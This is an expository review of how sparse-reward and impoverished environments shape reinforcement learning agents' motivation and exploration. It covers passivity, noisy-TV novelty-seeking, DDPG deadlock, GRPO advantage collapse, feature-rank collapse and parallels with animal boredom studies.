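# What impoverished training environments do to agent motivation and exploration

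## What makes a training environment poor, and what passivity and novelty-seeking mean

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an *agent* improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The agent can learn only from what its surroundings offer, and some surroundings offer very little. The score may hardly ever change, every place may look like the last, or the agent's actions may make no difference. Researchers call such an environment impoverished. Psychologists and animal scientists have studied similar conditions for longer, by paying volunteers to see and hear almost nothing and by raising animals in the dark or in bare cages. Both groups want to know how such conditions affect motivation and exploration. The agent or animal may do less and less, chase any stimulation it can get, or become unable to learn.

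### An agent in a maze

One example is a maze with ten forks in a row. At each fork, the agent can turn left, turn right or wait. One turn leads to the next fork, and the other leads to a dead end, which sends the agent back to the entrance for another attempt. The exit is behind the tenth fork, and reaching it earns one point, the only reward in the maze. The layout stays the same across attempts, but the agent does not know it at the start.

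The *environment* is everything outside the agent that responds to its actions, and a *state* is one situation the environment can be in, here the agent's position. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes: "always turn left" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at every fork". Learning means adjusting the policy to raise the *return*, the total reward the agent can expect from now on. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the goal as

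$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor that shrinks rewards lying further off. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now.

The point at the exit is an *extrinsic reward*, meaning one set by the task. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the designer's job as turning an abstract goal into concrete numbers. In the maze nearly all those numbers are zero, which makes the reward *sparse*. The agent does receive a zero at every step, but as Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, a zero adds nothing to the return. An agent that chooses each turn by coin toss gets all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts. Until then every attempt scores the same, so the agent can't tell from the score which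 turns were good. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, observe that simple strategies such as adding random noise to the agent's choices are often not enough when reward is this rare.

A common remedy is *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes from its own experience. It might be a bonus for reaching a place it has not yet visited, or for an observation it predicted badly. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the usual way of combining the two:

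$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}$$

Here $r_t^{e}$ is the extrinsic reward, $r_t^{i}$ is the intrinsic reward, or bonus, and $\beta$ is the bonus's weight. With this bonus, the agent earns a reward the first time it reaches the third fork, even though the exit is still eight turns away.

The line between extrinsic and intrinsic reward is less clear than the formula suggests, and Barto concedes that a formal distinction is elusive. Textbook diagrams show reward coming from outside the agent, but the "agent" in them is only the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward, and the "environment" includes the rest of its body and brain. A novelty bonus can therefore come from outside the agent and still be intrinsic. Under Belikov's more practical test, an intrinsic reward uses only what the agent has observed in its lifetime, not hidden facts about the environment.

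*Exploration* is behaviour that brings the agent new information, whether or not it also brings immediate reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) formalises this by comparing two policies according to whether the record collected under one could substitute for the record the other would have collected. An agent that has tried both turns at every fork can write out the journey any other policy would have produced, without taking another step. An agent that has waited at the entrance cannot do this, so it has explored less, regardless of either agent's score.

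### Four kinds of poverty

Rare reward is only one way for an environment to be poor. The ten-fork maze is poor in reward, but it has many places to go, and the agent's choices decide where it ends up.

If we replace the maze with a single room containing a lever that gives a point at every press, reward is plentiful, but the room lacks distinct states. After a press or two, the agent has nothing left to find out.

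An environment can also be poor in *consequences of action*. Jam the doors of the maze, and turning left, turning right and waiting all leave the agent where it stood. A quantity called empowerment measures this. Belikov defines it as the greatest amount of information that the agent's action can carry about the state that follows:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid S = s)$$

Here $A$ is the action, $S'$ is the next state, $I$ is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in state $s$. When nothing is random, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of different next states the agent can reach. At an open fork the agent can reach three (further on, the dead end, or the same place), so its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, while at a fork with jammed doors it is zero. An agent strapped to a cart that rolls through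 a hundred decorated rooms would meet many states but have no empowerment in any of them.

*Reduced sensory input* leaves the world unchanged but reduces what the agent perceives. In a maze filled with fog, for example, the forks and turns work as before, but every fork looks identical, so an agent without memory must follow the same rule at each one. If the correct route has five left turns and five right turns, no such rule does better than flipping a coin at each fork.

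Studies of people and animals seldom vary just one of these kinds of poverty at a time. Volunteers in an isolation room lose sights and sounds, and they also have nothing to do. A bare cage deprives an animal of objects both to look at and to handle. When such a study finds an effect, it may be hard to tell which kind of poverty caused it.

Variety and control also do not guarantee that there is anything to learn, as Viteri and colleagues show with an imaginary machine. It has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent picks one of two permanent modes, inspection or play, and it can hear the alarm in both. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the display stays dark. Play keeps the display running, with digits that respond to the buttons and colours that come up at random, all according to a rule the agent already knows. Play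 offers more variety and control, with empowerment of one bit each time the display updates, against zero under inspection. But the display in play mode never shows whether the alarm will ring, and even after a million silent steps the agent cannot rule out a late alarm.

Several standard intrinsic rewards nonetheless favour play. A bonus for rarely seen observations favours it over any horizon of 64 steps or more, and rewards for surprising observations and for empowerment favour it when future reward is discounted. These are proofs about the best possible policy under each reward, in an example built to expose the problem. They do not show how often trained agents behave this way.

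### During and after

How an agent behaves in a poor environment is a separate question from how an agent trained there behaves after moving to a richer one. Readers can easily mistake evidence on one for evidence on both.

In the maze with jammed doors, an agent that settles into waiting has made no mistake, since no action would have earned or taught it anything. If it keeps waiting after the doors open, its training is still affecting its behavior, but how serious that is depends on whether the agent is still learning. With a frozen policy it will wait forever, whereas an agent that is still learning may wait for a hundred steps, stumble through a door and before long perform as well as any other agent. A test that covered only the first ten steps would miss this recovery.

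An impoverished environment can make people crave stimulation while they are in it and have trouble settling to work afterward. *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)* (Hebb, 1955) describes volunteers at McGill University in Montreal who were paid to lie in isolation with very little to see, hear or touch. They were content for perhaps four to eight hours, then developed a need for "stimulation of almost any kind". Some asked repeatedly for a recording of an old stock-market report. After leaving isolation, they reported that their motivation to study was seriously disturbed for 24 hours or more. The evidence for this later effect is their own account.

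### Four behaviours that are easy to confuse

*Passivity* means acting little, or stopping early, when the agent could have acted and learned from it. An agent that waits at an open fork whose passages it has never tried is passive, but one that waits at a jammed door is not. An experimenter who reports passivity therefore needs to show what the agent would have learned by moving, not only how many steps it stayed idle.

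*Degenerate novelty-seeking* is the persistent pursuit of stimulation that teaches the agent nothing and serves no task. Suppose one of the dead ends has a screen showing random pictures. An agent that gets a bonus for surprising observations may stand in front of it indefinitely (researchers call such a source a noisy TV). This agent looks passive because it has stopped moving, but if the screen is switched off, it will leave to look for something else, whereas a passive agent will stay.

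*Repetitive looping* is frequent action with almost no novelty, as when an agent paces between the entrance and the first fork. In *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, Meagher and Mason (2012) counted pacing and similar whole-body or upper-body movements as stereotypic once an animal had repeated them at least three times. Looping can be distinguished from novelty-seeking in the record of observations, because each lap is predictable from the last, unlike the random pictures.

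An agent that shows any of these behaviours may also be *unable to learn*. Researchers can test for this by making the task easy, with the exit behind the first fork and the point given every time, and ensuring that each agent reaches the exit a few times. They run the old agent alongside a newly initialised one of the same design. If only the new agent improves, the old one has lost some ability to learn, which better rewards alone will not restore. If both improve, the earlier idleness or pacing came more from what the environment offered than from an inability to learn.

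### Boredom, apathy and anhedonia

Animal researchers have the same difficulty, and they also describe behaviour in terms of moods. Meagher and Mason give the example of one pair of researchers who suggested that piglets in bare pens were bored, while another pair, with one member in common, described the same piglets as apathetic. Both pairs relied largely on the observation that the piglets were less active and less varied in their behaviour than piglets with enrichment (added objects, space, company or variety).

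They distinguish boredom, apathy and anhedonia by how each should affect interest in new stimuli. Boredom, a negative state caused by too little stimulation, should raise interest in everything, even unpleasant things. Apathy should lower interest in everything. Anhedonia, a reduced capacity for pleasure, should lower interest only in things that are normally rewarding.

| State | Aversive stimuli | Neutral stimuli | Rewarding stimuli |
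|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | High | High | High |
| Apathy | Low | Low | Low |
| Anhedonia | Normal | Normal by their definition, low in their own table | Low |

The mismatch in the bottom row appears in the paper itself. The definition in the text is more useful because it clearly distinguishes anhedonia from general disinterest.

The scheme only works with all three types of stimulus. An experimenter who offers only treats cannot tell apathy from anhedonia, since both predict that the animal will ignore the treats. Interest in treats also cannot establish boredom, because stress can sensitise the brain's reward system and make an animal keener on rewards but not on other stimuli. Sensitisation less easily explains interest in a puff of air or a handler's glove. Fear can also complicate the results, because a frightened animal is slow to touch a new object but keeps watching it. Meagher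 and Mason therefore recorded how long the mink took to make contact, how long contact lasted and how long they faced the object.

The review *Boredom and curiosity* (2024) notes that both states drive people to seek information, and that it is not easy to tell from an action which state caused it.

Researchers could run the same test on software. They would give the agent three new passages, one that loses it a point, one that does nothing and one that earns it a reward, then compare its visits with those of an agent from a richer environment. If the agent from the poorer environment visits all three more often, "boredom" is a fair label for its behaviour, though the label does not imply that the program feels anything. Such caution is normal even with animals. Meagher and Mason say they cannot determine with certainty whether the mink's experience resembles that of a bored person. Hebb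 (1949), in *The Organization of Behavior*, went further and held that all knowledge of another's feelings is "an inference from what he does".

### Where the two literatures began

The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb did some of the early work on living subjects. Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, records that Hebb's doctoral research at Harvard in the 1930s was on the vision of rats reared in the dark. In the 1940s Hebb found that rats raised at home as pets did better on maze problems than rats from ordinary laboratory cages. At that time he thought the brain was active by nature, so psychologists needed to explain only the direction of behaviour and its occasional absence. The McGill isolation study contradicted this view, because well-fed, comfortable volunteers could not follow a connected train of thought after four or five hours. Hebb then proposed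 that animals have a best level of arousal. They tend to repeat whatever raises arousal when it is below that level, including mild danger and difficult puzzles, and find it rewarding to lower arousal when it is above that level.

Research on artificial agents took up the subject with two papers by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. One of them, *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), proposed rewarding a controller whenever its model of the world made a wrong prediction. As the model improves, the reward for a familiar situation shrinks and the controller moves on. Schmidhuber describes the controller as "bored", in quotation marks, meaning only that its reward has fallen. The algorithm that learns to reach goals can also learn to be curious, without any separate machinery.

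The companion paper identified a flaw in rewarding the controller for prediction errors. Where part of the world is random, the model's predictions keep failing, so the controller keeps receiving reward and stays there. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, therefore suggested rewarding improvement in the model's predictions instead. In a test world of 100 states, partly random and partly predictable, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random search, which spent much of its time on states where the model had nothing to learn.

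## How scarce reward stops an agent acting and learning

Schmidhuber's curious controllers computed their own reward, so they had something to learn from even when the task gave none. An agent that depends on extrinsic reward may go through thousands of attempts without receiving any. Some agents then stop moving because the penalty for moving exceeds the reward they get from it. Others lose the ability to learn from reward, so supplying it later does not help. Both kinds of agent can behave identically, so an experimenter has to examine the learning rule and the network to tell them apart.

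### When moving costs more than it earns

Suppose a robot can earn 100 points by reaching a goal, but pays 0.1 points in energy for every step it moves. Each attempt, or *episode*, lasts 200 steps. The robot starts out moving at random, which takes it to the goal in one episode out of 1,000. Its average return from moving is

$$\frac{100}{1000} - 200 \times 0.1 = -19.9$$

while standing still returns 0. (The sum leaves out discounting and charges for all 200 steps even in the lucky episode, which hardly changes the result.) Walking straight to the goal in 50 steps would return 95, but nothing in the robot's experience points to that policy yet.

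Most learning algorithms change the policy gradually, and here the small changes lead away from the goal. If the robot moves half as often, it saves 10 points an episode and loses at most 0.1 points of expected reward from the goal. So it learns to move less, which makes reaching the goal even rarer. Random movement would break even only if it reached the goal in one episode out of five. Reaching the goal early by luck might stop this decline, but even if the robot kept moving at its original rate, it would have a 37% chance of never reaching the goal in its first 1,000 episodes.

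This robot is passive, since it could have moved and learned something. But its learning rule is working properly and has found the better of the two policies the robot has data on.

Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, a standard test problem, has the same structure. A car gets 100 points for reaching a flag on a hilltop and loses 0.1 times the square of its acceleration at each step. The car is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to gain momentum from the opposite hill. An episode can last 999 steps, and a car that accelerates fully throughout loses 99.9 points, almost as many as the flag is worth.

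In *GEP-PG*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) tried this problem with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a widely used algorithm for continuous actions such as how hard to accelerate. DDPG reached the flag within 50,000 steps in 22% of 1,000 trials with random noise on its actions, and in 42% of 1,000 trials with random noise on the policy network's weights. They also ran a search that ignored the reward and tried out varied policies. It reached the flag in every trial, after about 3,800 steps on average.

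Colas and colleagues attribute the gap to the energy penalty, from which DDPG learns to stop accelerating before it has found the flag. That is plausible, but the penalty probably does not explain the entire gap, because the two methods also explore differently. The search keeps one policy for a whole episode. DDPG's own success rate nearly doubled when only the type of noise changed.

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) provide more direct evidence in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* by varying the penalty itself. In their grid world, an agent has to visit three identical-looking tiles in a hidden order. It always earns 1 point for the first tile of an episode, then earns 1 point for each later tile in the right order and loses 1.5 for each wrong one. After the first tile, the next choice has a 50% chance of being right, so its average reward is −0.25. However,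 one guess would reveal the order, and the agent could then collect a point at every tile until the episode ended.

Agents trained alone learned to visit one tile and stop. This happened in all five runs, each with a different *seed* (the number that fixes a run's random choices). When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty, agents learned to go round the tiles much as experts did. Experts shared the grid with them in that test, but without a penalty for mistakes, the agents had no incentive to learn from the experts and developed solitary policies instead. The experts themselves had learned the penalised version with a penalty that started small and gradually grew. So the task was probably within the solo agents' ability, and the penalty for early mistakes had kept them from learning it.

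### When every action looks equally worthless

If moving is free, standing still has no advantage over moving. Learning can stall all the same. Many agents learn *action values*, written $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Q-learning, a common method, moves each estimate toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. When every reward is zero, only the second part remains, and that is a shrunken copy of another estimate. Suppose the agent keeps its values in a table, they start as small random numbers, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Each full round of updates then leaves the largest value at no more than 90% of its former size, and after 44 rounds it is below 1% of where it began. A neural network need not shrink its values so smoothly, but it faces the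 same targets.

Once every value is close to zero, the agent cannot rank its actions. Ndousse and colleagues describe a further consequence, using a room where an agent must fetch a key and pass through a door to reach a reward. A beginner sees an expert open the door, which is useful information. But the beginner's network predicts a value of zero for this new situation, and the target is also zero, so there is no error to train the network to represent the open door differently from anything else.

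Methods that adjust the policy directly have a similar problem. They change the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable weights and $R_t$ for the return after step $t$. If every $R_t$ is zero, the sum is zero, whatever the agent did or saw.

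When an agent's actions all have the same value, its behavior depends on how it breaks ties. If it chooses at random, it will wander. If it always takes the first action on its list, it will keep repeating that action, and it will look passive if the action happens to be "wait". Unlike the robot penalized for using energy, though, it has no reason to prefer waiting, and its first reward would create an error for it to learn from.

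One remedy is to give the network something else to predict, such as the agent's next view. When Ndousse and colleagues trained agents alongside experts, those without this extra task still stopped after one tile in every run, while most of those with it went on to outscore the experts. The successful agents let an expert make the guesses that could lose reward and then followed it. Solo agents with the same extra task still stopped after one tile, so forecasting alone was not enough.

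Too many updates on unrewarded attempts might also harm learning. In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents on a simple strategy game with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. One task was to produce combat units, which requires harvesting resources and building a barracks first. Over ten seeds, agents rewarded only for finished units scored 0.00 on average, while agents that also earned points for the intermediate steps scored 9.57. Huang and Ontañón suspected that training on so many zero-reward attempts made the policy settle too early on a few actions, so they tried skipping those updates.

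Skipping them did not help the sparse-reward agents, which still scored 0.00 at producing units. On an easier task, crossing the map to attack, their average fell from 3.30 to 0.00. The spread around 3.30 is what ten seeds would give if three scored 11 and the rest scored 0, so the drop may only mean that three lucky runs did not recur. The main obstacle for these agents was probably that they hardly ever reached a reward.

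### When reward arrives too late

An agent can also find reward regularly and still fail to learn from it. *The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) demonstrates this on a task so easy that poor exploration can hardly explain the failure. The agent starts at 0 on a line and can move up to 0.1 in either direction at each step. Any step that takes it below 0 earns 1 point and ends the episode, so half of all possible first moves succeed.

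DDPG with its usual noise solved the task in only 94% of runs. Matheron and colleagues then made one action in ten random, which guarantees at least a 5% chance of success on the first step of every episode. About 1% of 10,000 runs still failed after 100,000 steps. In every failed run, the policy had come to move right at full speed from every position. These agents kept reaching the reward through their random actions. After a failed episode of 50 steps, the networks trained on 5,000 stored samples, of which more than five on average contained a reward.

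What mattered was when the agent first found the reward:

| First reward found | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Within the first 50 steps | 100% |
| After more than 50 steps | 96% |
| Not within the first 1,600 steps | 87% |

The explanation lies in how DDPG divides the work between two networks. The *critic* estimates action values. The *actor* is the policy, and gives one action for each state. The actor never sees rewards directly. It checks whether the critic's estimate would rise if it changed its chosen action slightly, and moves in that direction:

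$$\Delta w = \alpha \sum_{s} \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a} \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial w}$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the change to one of the actor's weights, $\alpha$ sets the size of the update, and the sum runs over a sample of stored states. The first fraction is the slope of the critic at the action $a$ that the actor currently chooses, and the second is how far that action shifts when the weight changes.

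To test whether the actor and critic change before the first reward, Matheron and colleagues removed the reward and trained both networks on random states and actions. The actor still moved rapidly to full speed, either left or right, presumably because a newly initialised critic has accidental slopes and the actor follows them. This took about as many steps as the early period in which finding the reward matters most.

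Suppose the actor has drifted to the right. Below zero there is a reward, so the critic correctly assigns a value of 1 to any step that crosses zero at once. Every other step gets 0, because an agent that always moves right afterwards will never be paid. The values therefore form a cliff with flat ground on both sides:

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s + a < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

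The actor's choice, 0.1, is on the flat part, where the slope is zero, so the actor does not change. The critic's estimates are already correct for this actor, so the critic does not change either. Matheron and colleagues prove that in this state neither update has any effect, whichever samples the networks train on. They also tested this by letting the best possible policy choose all the actions after 20,000 steps, and the stuck agents did not recover even with this ideal data.

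The actor drifts right in about half of runs, but only 1% fail, because a neural network cannot represent a vertical drop in value. It usually smooths the drop into a slope, which the actor can follow back to the reward. A run fails when the network leaves a dip between the actor's choice and the reward, so that every small change to that choice lowers the estimated value.

The deadlock depends on this learning rule. When Matheron and colleagues had the actor compare 100 sampled actions and move toward the best, success quickly reached 100%. Success also quickly reached 100% with SAC (soft actor-critic), whose policy stays partly random. On a simulated running robot with sparse reward, they used a good ready-made policy in place of DDPG's own for one episode in every 20, so that DDPG's memory always held examples of success. DDPG improved but still did not fully solve the task. Other faults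 may contribute in a body with many joints, and Matheron and colleagues do not claim to have separated them.

### When every attempt gets the same mark

The training of language models has its own version of the problem. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common method for teaching models to solve mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to the same question, and an automatic checker gives each answer 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then scores each answer against the others in its group. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write this score, called the *advantage*, as

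$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the mark for answer $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's marks, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one answer out of eight is right, it gets an advantage of about 2.65, and each wrong answer gets about −0.38.

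If all eight are wrong, every mark equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Without $\epsilon$, the formula is undefined in this case, but *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations then set the advantage to zero.

How often a group gives no signal depends on the model's success rate on the question. At a 1% success rate, the chance that all eight answers are wrong is $0.99^8$, or about 92%. At a 99% success rate, all eight are right with the same probability.

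| Chance that one answer is right | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

Bigger groups help but take more compute. If each group has 64 answers to the question with a 1% success rate, 53% of groups would still give no signal. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that the learning signal is strongest at a success rate of 50%, where the marks vary most.

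In training runs on mathematics problems, He and colleagues found that 28–45% of groups gave no signal. Across 245 runs, the share of such groups early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The runs also differed in model size, difficulty and group size, which could each affect accuracy in other ways, so the figure is hard to interpret causally. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all its answers fail. This is close to circular, since a weak model will fail more problems completely.

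For agents that operate phone screens, *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) finds that uniform groups persist throughout training and tend to become more common as the agent becomes consistently right on some tasks and consistently wrong on others. In the paper's form of GRPO, the only training signal from a uniform group is a penalty for departing from an earlier version of the model.

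Several variants of GRPO change the formula without solving this. *Selective Rollout* (2026) explains that any baseline computed from the group itself gives zero when all the marks are equal. DAPO discards groups with equal marks and draws new questions, but only after the model has spent computing time answering the discarded ones. GRESO tries to predict which questions to skip. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes RL-ZVP, which builds a signal from the model's uncertainty about each word or word fragment.

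He and colleagues instead add imaginary marks to a uniform group before computing the mean and standard deviation. This cut the share of groups without a signal to 11–18% and raised accuracy by 4–6 percentage points. The gain suggests that the lack of a signal had been limiting accuracy. But when all eight answers are wrong, the imaginary marks give each one the same negative advantage, so the model still can't learn which was closest to being right.

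A model without a training signal keeps writing answers but doesn't learn from them. How much GRPO-trained agents explore has to be measured separately.

### When the network can no longer tell states apart

Long training without reward can also damage the network itself. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this damage by comparing two networks that both output zero. In one, the final layer's weights are zero, but the earlier layers still respond differently to different states. In the other, the internal units have become stuck at zero. The first network can adapt to a new reward much more easily.

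To measure such damage, Lyle and colleagues look at the network's *features*, the outputs of its last layer before the final one. They feed in $n$ states, record $d$ features for each, and arrange the numbers in a table $\Phi$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. The *feature rank* is

$$\hat{\rho} = \left|\left\{\sigma \in \mathrm{SVD}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Phi\right) : \sigma > \varepsilon\right\}\right|$$

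The singular values $\sigma$ measure how strongly the features extend in each independent direction. The feature rank is the number of singular values above a small threshold $\varepsilon$, set at 0.01 in the experiments. In a network with two features, if half the states produce (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), both singular values are about 0.71 and the rank is 2. If every state produces (1, 1), the rank is 1, and the final layer can't give different states different values. If every state produces (0.001, 0.001), the rank is 0. Researchers call the loss of distinctions between states *representation collapse*.

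Lyle and colleagues compared two Atari video games. In Pong, a point follows every rally, while in Montezuma's Revenge rewards are very rare. They trained three kinds of agent on each game, with three seeds for each kind, and measured feature rank on 5,000 states at intervals during training. Feature rank was higher in Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge it declined in several agents, most sharply in QR-DQN, which predicts the whole spread of possible returns and so has many outputs.

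Their mathematical analysis suggests why many outputs make things worse. Each output has to learn to predict zero. With enough independent outputs, the only features that satisfy all of them are themselves zero. In the idealised case, with infinitely many outputs whose weights stay fixed, the features follow

$$\Phi_t = e^{-t(I - \gamma P^{\pi})}\,\Phi_0$$

where $\Phi_0$ holds the initial features, $I$ is the identity matrix and $P^{\pi}$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the current policy. This shrinks to zero as training time $t$ grows. Real networks have finitely many outputs and learn in discrete steps, so the result is a guide rather than a proof about them. They also carry an additional risk. Many use units that output zero for any negative input, and a unit pushed into that range for every state receives no gradient and may never recover.

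One of the agents also had to predict the future totals of random, made-up rewards. These predictions were useless for the game, but they forced the network to keep distinguishing between states. In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent had a higher feature rank and scored better. In complex games with frequent rewards, the extra task could hurt performance, presumably because the made-up rewards interfered with the real ones.

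Lyle and colleagues also made Pong sparser by removing the penalty when the opponent scored. In one unlucky run, the agent's features collapsed, and it learned the game only after its feature rank had recovered. They take this as evidence that learning requires an adequate feature rank. But this was a single run, and the first few rewards could have raised both the rank and the score. Across harder Atari games, agents with low feature rank scored less than half as much as an average human, while those with high rank tended to do better, though not always. In games such as Tennis and Private Eye, agents made no consistent progress, and feature collapse does not seem to explain why.

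A stronger test is to prevent the collapse and see whether the agent then learns. Lyle and colleagues did this with InFeR (Initial Feature Regularization). They add $k$ extra outputs $g_i$ to the network and record what these produce before training, under the initial weights $\theta_0$. During training, the network pays a penalty whenever the extra outputs depart from a scaled-up copy of those initial values:

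$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InFeR}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(g_i(x;\theta) - c\, g_i(x;\theta_0)\big)^2\right]$$

The penalty used 10 extra outputs, a scale $c$ of 100, and a weight of 0.1 relative to the main objective. A network whose features have all gone to zero cannot reproduce varied outputs, so the penalty discourages this collapse.

In Montezuma's Revenge, InFeR substantially improved Rainbow, a strong agent that combines several techniques. It also helped double DQN, a simpler agent that explores only by taking occasional random actions. Double DQN normally scored zero throughout training, but with InFeR it overtook ordinary Rainbow in the last 40 million frames. Neither agent received a curiosity bonus, so poor exploration cannot be the only reason agents fail at this game. However, InFeR might also have changed which actions the agents tried by keeping the network's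 outputs varied.

InFeR improved Rainbow overall across all 57 Atari games, mostly in those where Rainbow had scored well below humans, but it slowed learning in some, including Asteroids. Doubling the width of the penalised layer reduced or eliminated the slowdown. Lyle and colleagues also attached untrained random features to the final layer, but this did not help. InFeR therefore seems to work by changing how the whole network learns, not merely by keeping some random features available.

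### Losing plasticity when reward is plentiful

This damage also has causes other than sparse reward. Lyle and colleagues directly tested *plasticity*, a network's ability to keep learning new things. They took networks from different stages of training, gave each the same limited time to imitate a new, randomly generated function, and measured the remaining error. In most games, later networks did modestly worse than earlier ones. This included games with frequent rewards, where feature rank showed no consistent decline. A network with high feature rank may therefore still have lost some of its ability to learn.

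The researchers found the same loss in networks that weren't playing a game. They trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, replacing the target function with a new one 30 times and giving the network a fixed amount of training on each. Small networks got steadily worse at fitting new targets, while the largest, with about a million weights, got better.

PPO agents also lose plasticity. In *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), Moalla, Miele and colleagues trained them on six Atari games and on simulated robots, with five seeds for each setting. They chose only one of the games, Gravitar, for its sparse reward. Feature rank here means the number of dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the features. In the policy network, it fell in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot setups. Performance collapsed in three of the games and on three of the four robots.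 Training for longer on each batch of experience made the collapse happen sooner. PPO's limit on policy changes did not prevent the collapse, because the limit stopped working as the features deteriorated.

The collapsed agents kept acting. In the case that Moalla and colleagues examined closely, nearly all the units in the last hidden layer had gone dead, so the policy gave the same, almost uniform mix of actions in every state. The agent was no longer responding to anything it saw, though its varied actions could be mistaken for exploration. It could not recover its earlier performance.

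In Gravitar, the critic's features collapsed before the policy's did, which may point to a separate role for scarce reward. In most of the other environments, the critic's features deteriorated markedly only after the policy had begun to fail and the agent was earning fewer rewards. A failing policy can thus reduce the reward an agent receives, which may in turn damage the critic.

*Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor–Critic Agents* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of changing targets by training a network to classify photographs and shuffling the labels every 20 epochs (passes through the data). More of the network's units became inactive and its features became less varied, while a network with fixed labels showed neither problem. The experiment involved no reward, but a reinforcement-learning agent faces similar shifts whenever its policy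 improves, because the returns its critic must predict also change.

To keep the features from all shrinking to zero, Obando-Ceron and colleagues divide them into groups and force each group to sum to one. On five simulated humanoid tasks, agents with this constraint learned faster and reached higher scores.

Scarce and plentiful reward can therefore harm a network in different ways. If reward never comes, the targets settle at zero, and fitting them doesn't require the network to distinguish between states. Frequent reward keeps the targets moving, and repeatedly refitting them can leave the network less able to fit the next one.

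An idle agent may thus have no incentive to act, or it may be unable to learn. Changing the reward can help to distinguish the two. Ndousse and colleagues' agents learned the task when there was no penalty for mistakes, whereas Matheron and colleagues' stuck agents failed to learn even from perfect examples. The comparison is incomplete because Ndousse and colleagues trained new agents without the penalty, in the presence of experts, rather than removing it for agents that had already learned to stop. Those agents had stopped because they lacked an incentive to act, but the study did not test whether they could still learn.

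## Curiosity rewards and the noisy-TV failure

Intrinsic rewards give an agent something to learn from when extrinsic reward is rare, but they are usually meant to fade as the agent gets used to its surroundings. Problems arise when the environment contains little besides something that never becomes familiar, such as a noisy TV.

### Counting visits

The simplest intrinsic reward depends on $n(s)$, the number of times the agent has visited state $s$. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give two common versions:

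$$r^i = \frac{1}{n(s)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r^i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

In the ten-fork maze, the agent earns 1 on its first visit to the third fork. On its fourth visit, it earns 0.25 under the first formula and 0.5 under the second. An untried passage now offers more, so the agent learns to go there instead.

Counting only works if the agent can recognise a state when it returns. An agent that uses a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would stay at one and the bonus would never fade. *Pseudo-counts* get around this by using a model that estimates how likely each observation is. The agent derives a count from how much that estimate changes after a visit, so a new image that resembles earlier ones has a count above zero.

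### Predicting the next observation

An agent can also reward itself for wrong predictions, as Schmidhuber's first curious controller did. But when the agent predicts camera images, irrelevant detail can account for most of the prediction error. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model could predict the position of every leaf, and the leaves don't affect the agent.

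Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) therefore predicts a short list of features instead of the whole image:

1. An encoder network turns the current observation $s_t$ into features $\phi(s_t)$, and the next one into $\phi(s_{t+1})$.
2. An *inverse model* receives both lists and guesses which action $a_t$ the agent took in between. Its mistakes train the encoder too.
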